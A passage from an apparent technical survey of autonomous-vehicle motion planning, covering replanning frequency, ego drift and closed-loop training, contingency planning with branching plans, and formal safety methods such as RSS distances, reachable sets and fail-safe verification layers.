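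Planning and steering can also run at different rates. In simulation, *ROSE-Drive* (2026) skips the large model on about 71% of steps, while a feedback controller continues to use current observations. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) suggests running its model, which takes 1.1 seconds, about once a second, with a faster controller beneath it. Such a controller keeps the car on its path but doesn't react to a pedestrian unless it has its own collision check. Without one, the car could take up to about 2.1 seconds to react, travelling about 28 metres at 30 mph.

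### When frequent replanning causes more collisions

Yadav and colleagues show why the shortest replanning period, though it minimizes delay, may not be best when a learned model chooses the ego vehicle's path. Their model predicts that path for the next six seconds. The simulated car drives the first part of the prediction, then the model predicts again from wherever the car has ended up, and this repeats until the six seconds are over. All other road users follow their recorded paths, so they cannot react to the car.

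The researchers compared two ways of training the same model. *Open-loop training* uses only recorded states, while *closed-loop training* adds states that the model has driven itself into. They tested each version with a single six-second plan, a new plan every two seconds, and a new plan every half second. They used a small model called LMFormer-D for the first two datasets below and an unmodified QCNet for Argoverse 2. The figures are percentages of runs, averaged over five training runs with different random starting points.

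| Data and replanning period | Collisions, open-loop training | Collisions, closed-loop training | Off road, open-loop training | Off road, closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, one plan | 2.97 | 2.96 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| nuScenes, 2 s | 2.49 | 2.38 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| nuScenes, 0.5 s | 3.95 | 3.08 | 5.65 | 1.86 |
| DeepScenario, one plan | 2.23 | 1.90 | 7.26 | 6.03 |
| DeepScenario, 2 s | 1.75 | 1.33 | 5.64 | 4.72 |
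| DeepScenario, 0.5 s | 4.46 | 2.92 | 22.28 | 8.62 |
| Argoverse 2, one plan | 1.64 | 1.69 | 11.76 | 11.99 |
| Argoverse 2, 2 s | 1.98 | 1.87 | 13.66 | 13.13 |
| Argoverse 2, 0.5 s | 2.84 | 2.35 | 16.67 | 15.07 |

On nuScenes and DeepScenario, replanning every 2 seconds led to fewer collisions than following a single plan, probably because the model could respond to traffic it had not predicted. Replanning every half second led to more collisions than either. On Argoverse 2, each increase in replanning frequency led to more collisions, even after closed-loop training.

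Closed-loop training helps more when the planner replans more often. With replanning every half second, it cut collisions by 22% on nuScenes, 35% on DeepScenario and 17% on Argoverse 2. But shortening the replanning period from 2 seconds to half a second still raised the closed-loop model's collision rate, from 2.38% to 3.08% on nuScenes and from 1.33% to 2.92% on DeepScenario.

The errors that build up here are ego drift. Other road users follow their recordings, so every new cycle gives the model their exact positions, and more frequent cycles can only make that information fresher. But the ego vehicle's history fills up with positions that the model itself produced. This probably does damage because small position errors look like changes of speed. If the newest position is off by 10 centimetres and the one before it was half a second earlier, the car's apparent speed is wrong by 0.2 metres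 per second, which adds up to 1.2 metres over six seconds.

The timing of the collisions also points to a gradual build-up. With half-second replanning on nuScenes, the two versions had indistinguishable collision rates for the first 1.5 seconds, after which the rates separated. Yadav and colleagues also checked whether training a drifted car to rejoin the recorded path makes it swerve or brake abruptly. Sideways movements were almost never uncomfortable after either kind of training. Changes in acceleration exceeded the comfort limit in 0.10% of cases after closed-loop training and 0.44% after open-loop training.

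The gains on Argoverse 2 may be smaller because the dataset records ten positions a second instead of two. Yadav and colleagues suggest that this finer data keeps the open-loop model from drifting as far. The dataset also lacks exact vehicle sizes, so the researchers used averages to detect collisions and departures from the road, which adds error to both measurements.

These results concern a model that drives on its own predictions. If a predictor forecasts only other road users and a separate planner follows a mapped lane, the planner steers the car back towards the lane, which prevents most of this drift and makes frequent replanning much safer.

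### Training a model on its own states

DAgger, the remedy by Ross and colleagues, requires an expert who can supply the right action in every situation the learner reaches. Asking human drivers to do this for millions of situations is impractical, so later methods get the right action from other sources. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) uses an automated expert in the CARLA simulator and simulates the expert's solution to check that it works before training on it. This check assumes that other road users don't react for a short time. The method also depends on CARLA, which limits its use with real recordings.

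A recording contains one expert solution, the path the human driver took, but that path is useful for training only if the car is still attempting the same manoeuvre. If the human turned left and the model has gone straight on, steering back to the recorded path would mean driving across the junction.

Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, solve this with a method called CAT-K, short for "closest among top-K". They apply it to models that simulate traffic by picking each half-second movement from a list of 2,048. Training repeats three steps:

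1. List the K movements that the model considers most likely.
2. Carry out the one that ends closest to the recorded position, and continue from there.
3. Train the model, in the state it has reached, to choose the movement that leads back closest to the recording.

The car follows the model's own choices completely when K = 1, but if K covers the whole list, it follows the recording as closely as possible and never makes a mistake to learn from. Zhang and colleagues used K = 32 for their main result. Their fine-tuned model with 7 million parameters scored 0.770 for realism on Waymo's traffic simulation benchmark, compared with 0.761 for a model with 102 million. Their best version without CAT-K scored 0.767, so part of the gain came from other improvements.

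Training on rollouts without this guidance, in which the model chose at random among its five most likely movements, lowered realism from 0.758 to 0.648 in a smaller test. For a separate model that drives only the ego vehicle, CAT-K cut collisions from 5.7% to 4.2% and departures from the road from 0.53% to 0.35%. Training on the ego model's unguided choices reduced collisions by almost as much but raised departures from the road to 1.4%.

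*RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025; presented at CVPR 2026) extends the idea to models that take in camera images and output a trajectory several seconds long. CAT-K cannot easily handle these models because they have no short list of movements and there is no simple formula for the steering that leads back to the recording.

In RoaD, the model proposes 64 trajectories, and the simulated car follows the one closest to the recording over the next two seconds. If that trajectory is more than 3 metres from the recording on average, the software blends it gradually into the recorded path. The model then trains on the trajectories that the car followed, as if they were recordings of a human driver.

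The researchers generated three 20-second rollouts in each of 8,251 scenes reconstructed from real drives, and tested the result in 920 other scenes. The score is the average distance in kilometres between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the marked lanes.

| Version | Driving score | Collisions | Off road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.44 | 5.3% | 28.3% |
| More training on real recordings | 0.42 | 6.3% | 27.8% |
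| Training on the recordings, redrawn by the simulator | 0.50 | 4.6% | 25.8% |
| RoaD | 0.63 | 2.4% | 21.0% |
| RoaD, second round | 0.66 | 4.2% | 19.7% |

The second and third rows show that neither extra training nor familiarity with the simulator's images accounts for most of the improvement. The second round of RoaD raised the overall score but also the collision rate. The gain was smaller when Garcia-Cobo and colleagues tested the model in scenes reconstructed with a different technique. Across 75 scenes, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.75 with the familiar technique and from 0.33 to 0.58 with the other one. The gain could be smaller still on a real road. As in the tests by Yadav and colleagues, the other road users followed their recorded paths.

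Researchers have not settled how closely rollouts should follow the recording. *OPTED* (2026) lets the model drive freely and has a teacher model supply the right action. With equal training, this outperformed a variant of RoaD on two driving models. The paper attributes the difference to RoaD's rollouts staying too close to the recording and its training targets often being unsafe or far from ideal. A good teacher removes the need to stay near the human's path, which may explain why free rollouts worked in *OPTED* but not for Zhang and colleagues.

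Speed can drift as well as position. *Lao Siji* (2026) retrains openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, on states from its own driving. In simulation, the original model's plan gradually slowed towards a stop. A plausible cause is that each slightly slow plan slows the car, and the model then treats the lower speed as normal. The new training targets bring the car back to the speed of the human driver or the surrounding traffic when it has nothing to yield to.

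### Why the training cuts gradients between cycles

Yadav and colleagues let the model drive without guidance, but they avoid the wrong-manoeuvre problem by choosing the mode closest to the recording at the start and following it to the end. Each mode therefore learns only from states that it produced itself, which the paper calls *on-policy* training. On nuScenes, they compared this with choosing the closest mode again at every cycle, so that modes also had to learn from states that other modes had produced. With replanning every half second, on-policy training reduced the final error of the top-ranked trajectory from 12.5 metres to 7.9 and the collision rate from 3.5% to 3.1%. With replanning every 2 seconds, however, it raised the collision rate from 1.9% to 2.4%.

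The second design choice concerns *gradients*, which measure how a change in each of the model's parameters would change the error. In a rollout, the error of the second prediction depends on both that prediction and the position where the first one left the car. If the gradient passes through that position, training can reduce the second error by changing the first prediction.

Letting the gradient flow from the second prediction back into the first allows a shortcut. Suppose the model predicts poorly when it starts in the middle of a bend. Training could teach it to predict better from there, or it could change the first prediction so that the car is still short of the bend when the second one begins. The shortcut works only if the second prediction comes at exactly that moment. Cutting the gradient makes training treat the car's position as fixed, like a measurement, so the only way to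 reduce the second error is to predict better from that position.

To test this, Yadav and colleagues trained models with replanning periods of 1.5, 2 and 3 seconds and tested them at periods from 0.5 to 6 seconds. Each model trained without the cut had its lowest collision rate at the period used in training. Models trained with the cut also did well at shorter periods. These results fit the shortcut explanation, which the paper presents as a hypothesis. They also suggest a way to save compute in training, because a model trained with the cut can use few cycles per rollout and then drive with more.

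Among the models with the cut, the one trained with a 2-second period had the fewest collisions at periods of 1 second or less. A longer period in training leaves too little of the six-second recording to learn from after each new prediction, while a shorter one gives errors too little time to build up.

Cutting the gradient is often necessary anyway, because a simulator that renders camera images may not let gradients through, or may need too much memory to do so. *Apollo World* (2026), which trains a traffic simulation model on its own rollouts, also blocks gradients through the states it feeds back.

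Neither kind of training teaches the model much about how other drivers respond. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) train the ego model among a mixture of replayed cars and cars controlled by a second model. They report up to 27% fewer collisions than open-loop training on nuScenes and up to 79.5% fewer on DeepScenario, in tests where the other cars followed their recordings. But when Yadav and colleagues tried simulated cars of this kind, the cars almost exactly repeated their recorded paths, and the results were the same as with plain replay. The benefit of reactive traffic in training is still uncertain.

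### Forecasts that flicker between cycles

More frequent forecasts also give the prediction more chances to change. In six seconds, a planner acts on 12 forecasts if it replans every 0.5 seconds and 60 if it replans every 0.1 seconds. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes when the predicted probability of a left turn exceeds 0.5, and that probability alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 from one forecast to the next. At ten forecasts a second, the car brakes and releases the brake five times a second, although nothing on the road has changed.

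One way to reduce this is to reuse earlier forecasts inside the predictor. SHARP, for instance, gathers map information around the endpoints of its previous forecast, which links each forecast to the last one. Software outside the predictor can also combine the probabilities:

new value = 0.7 × previous value + 0.3 × latest probability

With this rule, an output that alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 settles into a range of 0.49 to 0.51. That range still crosses 0.5, so the planner also needs two thresholds, for example one at 0.6 to start braking and one at 0.4 to stop braking. Smoothing also slows the reaction. If the probability really jumps from 0.3 to 0.9, the smoothed value is 0.48 after one cycle and 0.61 after two, so the car brakes one cycle later than it would without smoothing. A safer version raises the value immediately when the danger increases and smooths only decreases.

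Software can average predicted positions in the same way, after matching each new mode to the old one with the most similar path over the time they share. The average should leave out the first second or two of the forecast, where older predictions would hide the fact that a car has just begun to brake.

Steadier forecasts do not necessarily make driving safer. Tran and colleagues found only a weak correlation between temporal consistency and driving performance for both planners they tested. Those planners controlled only the car's speed, so the test did not measure how flickering forecasts affect steering. Smoothing is worth adding if the plan itself keeps changing, but a team should check that the smoothing does not hide real changes.

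### Choosing a replanning period

1. **Measure the delay on the vehicle**, from the sensor to the brakes and steering, with all the other software running. Use the 95th percentile instead of the average, as *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* does for its deadline.
2. **Set the longest acceptable reaction time.** The stopping times for choosing the horizon assumed half a second before braking. The period plus the delay must fit within it.
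3. **Find the shortest period the computer can sustain.** Unless computations overlap, a new cycle cannot start before the last one ends, and it may have to wait for the next sensor frame. If the computation takes up to 0.18 seconds and frames arrive every 0.1 seconds, the shortest period is 0.2 seconds. If the brakes and steering add another 0.1 seconds, the longest reaction time is 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.48 seconds, or 6.4 metres at 30 mph.
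4. **Run the fast tasks separately.** If the planner is too slow for step 2, a faster model or an independent collision check has to cover sudden events.
5. **Test several periods in closed loop**, such as 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds, with the measured delay included and the simulator running during computation. Record collisions, departures from the road, the car's offset from its lane, progress and comfort, and repeat the test with several separately trained copies of the model.
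6. **Find out why a period fails.** If results get worse as the period gets longer, the plans are going stale. If they get worse as it gets shorter, even though the other cars follow their recordings exactly, the likely cause is ego drift. The remedies are closed-loop training, a pull towards a mapped lane, or driving more of each plan while a separate check watches for sudden events.
7. **Count reversals**, meaning cycles in which the plan switches from braking to accelerating or from one lane to another and soon switches back. If shorter periods produce many more of them, add smoothing or a second threshold and repeat the test.
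8. **Choose the period with the fewest collisions among those that meet step 2.** If several are about equal, the longer one leaves more time for a better model. Repeat the test after every change to the model, because retraining can move the best period.

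## Planning for several futures and keeping a safe way out

Frequent replanning corrects a forecast that is a few metres off, but it may come too late when the forecast is for the wrong manoeuvre, such as when a driver who was expected to wait pulls out. The Cruise left-turn crash, described in the section on public roads, involved this kind of error.

Planners have two defences against forecast error. A *contingency plan* includes a response to each of several forecasts. A *safety check* tests, without using a learned forecast, whether the ego vehicle could still avoid a collision if other road users did anything that physics and traffic law allow.

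### A plan with branches

A contingency plan is shaped like a tree. Its trunk, the first part of the plan, is the same whatever happens. It then splits into branches, each safe for one forecast. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review this kind of planning in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* and call the events it handles "known unknowns". For example, engineers know that a waiting car may pull out, but not whether or when a particular one will.

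The planner still minimises a total penalty, but now over all branches:

minimise Σ_s w(s) · Σ_k J(z(k, s), u(k, s))

Here s numbers the branches, k numbers the time steps, and w(s) is the weight of a branch. As before, z is the state of the ego vehicle, u is the control input and J is the penalty for one step. Each branch must avoid collisions in its own forecast. One further condition creates the trunk:

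u(k, i) = u(k, j) for all branches i and j, at every step k before the branching time

Without a shared trunk, the planner would find the best plan for each forecast separately, and the plans could differ from the first step. The car could not use them, because it isn't yet clear which forecast is right. The controller carries out only the start of the trunk, and the planner then builds a new tree from new measurements.

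Contingency planning reduces to a simpler method at either extreme of the branching time. If the branching time is zero, there is no trunk, and the other driver's intention must already be known. If it lies beyond the horizon, the tree becomes a single path that has to be safe in every forecast, which often means stopping.

### The cost of delaying a decision

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second and a car is waiting in a side road 60 metres ahead. The car may stay there, or it may pull out and block the lane. One branch of the plan drives on, and the other stops before the side road, braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. (The example leaves out the delay of the software and brakes.)

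A stop at that deceleration takes 28 metres. If the ego vehicle holds its speed, it has to start braking within (60 − 28.1) / 15 = 2.1 seconds. Emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared extends the limit to 3.1 seconds, after which the stopping branch is no longer feasible.

If the planner expects to know within two seconds whether the car will pull out, the trunk can hold its speed and waiting costs nothing. If the answer comes later, the trunk has to slow down to keep the stopping branch open. The gentlest steady braking, d, that does this for a decision after T seconds satisfies

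(15 − dT)² / (2 × 4) = 60 − 15T + dT²/2

The left side is the distance needed to stop after the decision, and the right side is the distance remaining.

| Decision after | Braking on the trunk | Speed at the decision | Time lost if the car stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | none | 15 m/s | none |
| 3 s | 0.9 m/s² | 12.3 m/s | 0.4 s |
| 4 s | 1.4 m/s² | 9.4 m/s | 1.4 s |
| 5 s | 1.7 m/s² | 6.7 m/s | 2.9 s |
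| Never | 1.9 m/s² | 0 (after 8 s) | a full stop |

The last column assumes that the ego vehicle speeds up again at 1.5 metres per second squared. Each extra second of waiting adds more delay than the one before. The last row shows the single path that is safe in both futures, on which the ego vehicle stops even if the other car never moves.

Deciding too early can instead lead to hard braking. If the ego vehicle holds its speed and the car pulls out after 2.5 seconds, stopping requires braking at 5 metres per second squared, or 7.5 if the car pulls out after 3 seconds. Rebuilding the tree in every cycle reduces this risk. In this example, a planner that always expects to learn within two seconds whether the car will pull out would begin to slow after about 0.1 seconds, because each new tree must still contain a comfortable stop.

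### Choosing the branching time

According to Zheng and colleagues, some planners branch when the ego vehicle's best paths for the different forecasts are a set distance apart. Others branch when the forecast distributions differ enough to tell apart. Both methods are fast but depend on hand-tuned thresholds. Newer methods optimise the branching time together with the path.

A plan with several branches helps only if the car can still follow each one when the forecasts separate. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the latest possible branching time. It works backwards from the branches to find the last moment at which full acceleration would still take the car into the faster branch and full braking would still take it into the slower one.

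In a simulated junction with 12 other road users, the forecasts took 1.7 seconds to separate, but the car could still choose either branch of its plan for only 0.9 seconds. The planner replaced the faster branch with a more cautious one that allowed the longer wait, and the car completed its turn. A version without this step failed to cross safely. This was a single scene, but the conflict is common. A merging car that slows down to wait for more information, for example, may lose the gap ahead.

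### Selecting and weighting the branches

*Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024) uses one branch for each mode it includes. The number of possible branches grows quickly. For example, three agents with six modes each can combine in 216 ways. Keeping only the most probable modes saves time, but it can remove the unlikely left turn that the ego vehicle most needs to prepare for.

Bouzidi and colleagues instead group forecasts that call for the same response. For each forecast, they calculate the corridor of positions that the ego vehicle could safely occupy over the next four seconds. They then compare corridors at each time step:

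overlap = shared area / combined area

The planner calculates the similarity of two corridors by multiplying their overlaps at all 41 steps. If every step overlaps by 95%, the similarity is 0.95⁴¹ = 0.12. If there is any step where they don't overlap, it is zero. When the similarity exceeds a threshold, the planner merges the two corridors and adds their probabilities. It keeps only the shared area, so one branch is safe in both forecasts.

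The researchers tested this in 100 random simulated merges with three other vehicles.

| Planner | Successful merges | Aborted | Collisions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest forecast only | 87% | 7% | 6% | 36 ms |
| One path safe in four forecasts | 87% | 13% | 0% | 64 ms |
| Four branches, no grouping | 92% | 7% | 1% | 233 ms |
| Two branches after grouping | 96% | 4% | 0% | 64 ms |
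| Three branches after grouping | 96% | 4% | 0% | 99 ms |

The single cautious path avoided collisions by giving up more often. Grouping cut the computing time by almost three quarters, and a third branch brought no further successes. The safety differences are less certain, since a planner with no collisions in 100 runs could still have a true collision rate of up to 3%. When grouping left more corridors than the planner had branches, the planner kept only the most probable ones, so some forecasts could still be left uncovered. The section on testing predictor and planner together gives results from recorded city traffic.

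The weights determine how the trunk balances the branches. In the example of the waiting car, suppose the decision comes after two seconds. If the trunk holds its speed, a stop requires braking at 3.75 metres per second squared. If it slows at 1 metre per second squared, the stop requires only 2.6, but the ego vehicle loses 0.2 seconds when the car stays put. Suppose the planner's penalty is 1 point for each second lost plus 0.1 points times the square of the braking needed for a stop. Slowing then has the lower expected penalty when the probability of the car pulling out is above 24%.

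Giving a branch a low weight makes its stop less comfortable, but the stop remains possible because the plan must still avoid a collision in every branch. Removing the branch also removes the requirement to avoid a collision in it.

If a planner treats a collision as a large penalty instead of forbidding it, a plan's average penalty can be low even when the plan has a small chance of a collision. Suppose the penalty is 1 with probability 0.7, 2 with probability 0.28, and 50, for a collision, with probability 0.02. The average is about 2.3. Many planners therefore use *conditional value at risk*, the average over the worst outcomes. For the worst 5%, it is (0.02 × 50 + 0.03 × 2) / 0.05, or about 21.

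The probabilities may also depend on what the ego vehicle does, since slowing down can encourage the waiting driver to pull out. *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control* (2021) models the other driver's reactions inside the tree and has an adjustable risk level that reflects how far engineers trust the model. Such a planner may also speed up because it predicts that the driver will then wait, which is dangerous if the model is wrong.

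### When no branch fits

A contingency plan's guarantee covers only the futures in its tree. Suppose one branch assumes the waiting car pulls out after two seconds and drives away, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. The ego vehicle is then 30 metres behind and can avoid it by braking at only 1.75. If the car stalls across the lane instead, the ego vehicle must brake at 3.75 to stop in time. If it has already followed the gentler branch for one second, it must brake at 5.5. After a second and a half, it must brake at slightly more than 8, which exceeds the emergency braking limit of 8.

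In this case the new forecast has to reflect the stall within about a second. As a precaution, the planner can include a branch in which the agent stops at the worst place, even if the predictor doesn't list it. It can also watch for agents that leave every predicted region, using conformal margins as a measured boundary. Neither precaution helps with an event that the software can't represent, such as a road closure that its map and categories don't cover.

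Zheng and colleagues describe a system that uses a language model in two stages to handle unusual scenes. A fast test flags the scene, and a slower stage decides how to respond while a branching planner keeps several fallback trajectories possible. The evidence for such methods is mostly experimental, while methods for physical hazards often come with proofs.

A tree also doesn't cover what happens after its horizon. Planners can address this by requiring every branch to end in a state from which the car can remain safe, such as standing still away from crossing traffic. This needs a definition of safety that doesn't depend on the forecast.

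### A safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a formal model of safe driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It aims to ensure that the ego vehicle never causes a collision, not that it is never in one, because no car can rule out being hit.

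For a car following another, RSS assumes a bad case. The lead car brakes as hard as the model allows. The ego vehicle accelerates throughout its response time, ρ, then brakes no harder than a modest minimum. The smallest safe gap is the difference between their stopping distances:

d_min = v_r · ρ + ½ · a_acc · ρ² + (v_r + ρ · a_acc)² / (2 · b_ego) − v_f² / (2 · b_lead)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a_acc is the ego vehicle's maximum acceleration during the response, b_ego is its minimum braking, and b_lead is the lead car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

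Take two cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, ego braking of 4 and lead braking of 8:

d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 21² / 8 − 20² / 16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

At 20 metres per second, that is a gap of two seconds. The result depends strongly on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
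| Lead car brakes at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Lead car stops dead | 65 m |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² | 13 m |
| Response takes 1.5 s | 73 m |

When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires a *proper response*. During the response time, the ego vehicle may not accelerate by more than a_acc. It must then brake at b_ego or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is already stopped and the gap is too small, it must stay stopped.

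Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this prevents the ego vehicle from running into the car in front. At the last moment when the gap was safe, it was large enough for the worst case, and the proper response keeps the ego vehicle within that worst case. The cars therefore either return to a safe gap or stop without touching. The same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks. The computer can check each surrounding car separately and apply the strictest limit on acceleration, because the rules never require the ego vehicle to accelerate for the sake of a car behind it.

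Two cars heading towards each other need a gap that covers both stopping distances. If each car is travelling at 10 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, with the same response time and acceleration as before, each needs 20.4 metres, so the gap must be about 41 metres. The paper also extends the rules to sideways movements, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the rules for movement along the road with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software and motion. The proof shows that no collision occurs if the assumptions hold. The paper also turned the model into Python code that can detect when simulated cars depart from the model.

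### Every position an agent could legally reach

A distance formula is simple on a single lane, but it needs new rules for each kind of encounter. *Reachable sets* are more general. Software calculates every position an agent could occupy at each future moment, given its measured position and speed, limits on its acceleration, and the traffic rules. A plan is safe if the ego vehicle never overlaps the agent's set for the same moment.

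Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, calculate such sets for cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The sets account for measurement errors and are limited by rules from the international convention on road traffic, which users can switch off individually. The method also places "phantom" road users in areas hidden from the ego vehicle's sensors, so a side road the sensors can't see counts as possibly occupied.

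The drawback is that the sets grow quickly. The next table shows distances from the starting point for a car that is travelling at 20 metres per second, can brake or accelerate at 8 metres per second squared, and never exceeds 25 metres per second.

| After | Nearest position | Farthest position | Stretch of road covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 16 m | 23 m | 7 m |
| 2 s | 24 m | 48 m | 24 m |
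| 3 s | 25 m | 73 m | 48 m |
| 5 s | 25 m | 123 m | 98 m |
| 8 s | 25 m | 198 m | 173 m |

The car can also change lanes, so the set soon covers every lane in its direction. An ego vehicle that started beside it and held its speed would be 160 metres along the road after eight seconds, well inside the set. A planner that had to avoid the sets for the whole eight seconds would reject ordinary driving on a busy road.

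Traffic rules make the sets smaller. Koschi and Althoff account for the safe distance that other drivers must keep from the ego vehicle, which rules out the most abrupt cut-ins. Even with such rules, the sets are too large for long plans.

### Short fail-safe plans

A *fail-safe trajectory* is a manoeuvre, checked in advance, that brings the vehicle to a safe state if it can no longer follow its main plan. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, place a safety layer between the planner and the controller. In every cycle:

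1. The planner proposes a long trajectory based on ordinary forecasts, such as other cars keeping their speed.
2. The safety layer calculates the reachable sets of other road users for a few seconds ahead.
3. It keeps the first part of the proposed trajectory and attaches a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking or moving onto the hard shoulder. A search finds the latest point at which this manoeuvre can start.
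4. It checks the combined trajectory against the sets, allowing for errors in measurement and steering.
5. If there is no overlap, the car drives the first part and stores the manoeuvre. If there is an overlap, or the computation fails, the car carries out the manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle.

The stored manoeuvre is still safe because the earlier check covered everything the other road users were allowed to do. The argument has the same form as the RSS proof.

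The planner avoids the growth of the sets because only the first part of its long plan and the fail-safe manoeuvre have to be clear of them. The rest of the plan can rely on ordinary forecasts, since the car will check it again before driving it. Each new measurement also replaces the old set with a much smaller one.

When one car follows another, only the near edge of the lead car's set of possible positions may matter. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and the lead car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after 25 metres, and the near edge of its set stays there. An ego vehicle that holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 60 metres to stop. A gap of 35 metres is therefore enough, however far ahead the set extends. The RSS gap is 5.4 metres longer because it allows for the ego vehicle accelerating during the response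 time.

The researchers tested the framework in two simulated scenes, with horizons of four and five seconds. On a motorway, the fail-safe manoeuvre was to move the ego vehicle onto the hard shoulder if a car in the next lane cut in. In a city, a pedestrian crossed on a red light 20 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 13.8 metres per second, and the stored manoeuvre prevented a collision. The calculations took 16 and 14 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, well within the 100-millisecond planning cycle.

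Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, applied this approach to critical city situations recorded in real traffic. The vehicle executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored all other road users, which is strong evidence that the safety layer does not depend on the planner's quality. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a press release from the researchers' university, TUM, Althoff said simulations had shown no loss of driving performance. Because the traffic was recorded, the tests can't show how drivers would react to the extra braking.

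Pek and Althoff ran the method in real time on a BMW 7-series test car, and Koschi and Althoff report that their prediction can support 50 updates a second. *SanDRA* (2025) applies a similar check to driving manoeuvres chosen by a language model. As long as the check's assumptions hold, the car still has a safe response when the language model chooses poorly.

### Objections and replies

**The assumed braking limits may be wrong.** A lead car that hits a stationary lorry decelerates at much more than 8 metres per second squared. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that their proof fails if the lead car brakes harder than assumed, but they reply that assuming unlimited braking would make the ego vehicle treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow. They want regulators to choose the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

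The formula also leaves some margin, because it assumes that the ego vehicle brakes gently. Suppose the gap is 40 metres and the lead car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. An ego vehicle that accelerates during its response and then brakes at only 4 would hit the lead car at 6.3 metres per second. If it brakes at 8, it stops within 38 metres and would avoid even a car that stopped instantly. The margin is much smaller on a slippery road, where the ego vehicle may be unable to brake at 8.

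Other drivers break the law, but Koschi and Althoff argue that a guarantee based on legal behaviour is better than none. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a tool that calculates reachable sets, stops applying a traffic rule to an agent as soon as it detects that the agent has broken it. The agent's reachable set then grows, leaving the ego vehicle less room to drive.

This protects the ego vehicle only once the violation is visible. Suppose a car approaches a red light at 15 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It can still stop until it is 14 metres from the line, so the software can't be sure it will run the light until 0.9 seconds before it does. The software could avoid this problem by assuming that any driver might run any red light, but then the ego vehicle could hardly ever cross a junction.

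The planner has to check that the exit is clear before the car enters a junction, because a junction is a dangerous place to stop. If a queue beyond the junction leaves less than one car length free, the car should wait at the line because the plan has no safe ending. A fail-safe manoeuvre must also end in a state that remains safe. For example, a car that has stopped just beyond a blind bend is still in danger. Zheng and colleagues warn that the fail-safe manoeuvre might itself cause a collision if other road users don't behave as assumed.

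**The ego vehicle can be struck from behind.** Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway, which cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. The only way to avoid such positions altogether is not to drive. Under RSS and reachable-set methods, the driver behind is responsible for a rear-end collision, which settles the legal question but does not protect the passengers.

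Braking no harder than necessary reduces the risk of being hit from behind. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared, that driver needs a gap of about 14 metres to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 8, the driver needs about 38 metres. Pek and colleagues penalise high acceleration and abrupt changes in it when they optimise a fail-safe manoeuvre. They do this to keep passengers comfortable if the danger suddenly passes, but gentler braking also helps the driver behind.

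All these checks also depend on perception, as does the rest of the car. A larger reachable set can cover an error in a cyclist's measured speed, but it can't account for a cyclist in plain view whom the sensors miss.

### Ordering the layers

Zheng and colleagues expect future systems to combine a slower planner that reasons about several futures with a faster filter that enforces safety. The methods in this section fit together as follows:

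| Layer | When it runs | What it relies on | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency planner | Up to about 10 times a second | Learned forecasts with conformal margins | Choose the path, speed and branches |
| Fail-safe check | On every new plan | Reachable sets and traffic rules | Reject a plan |
| Distance filter | At every control step | Measured gaps and speeds | Limit acceleration or brake |
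| Stored manoeuvre | When no new plan passes, or a component fails | The last successful check | Bring the car to a safe stop |

Each layer can override the ones above it, so the learned forecast influences how the car drives but can't cancel a safety check. The lower layers are also simpler and so easier to verify. Pek and colleagues point out that their planner can change without new certification, because only the safety layer has to be certified.

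A distance filter should change the planner's command as little as possible. Zheng and colleagues describe a common form, called a *control barrier function*, that limits how fast the car may use up its safety margin:

next margin ≥ (1 − γ) × current margin

If the gap exceeds the safe distance by 10 metres and γ is 0.05, the margin may shrink by at most half a metre in the next step. As the margin approaches zero, the permitted change does too, so the filter slows the car gradually. A filter that acts only at the boundary can switch on and off rapidly and make the ride jerky.

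A car needs the stored manoeuvre when a component fails because it may not have the time or information to make a new plan. Zheng and colleagues cite a "Blind Safe Stop" that guides a car to a halt using only its wheel-speed and steering sensors. The car therefore has to keep the manoeuvre in memory that survives a failure of the main computer.

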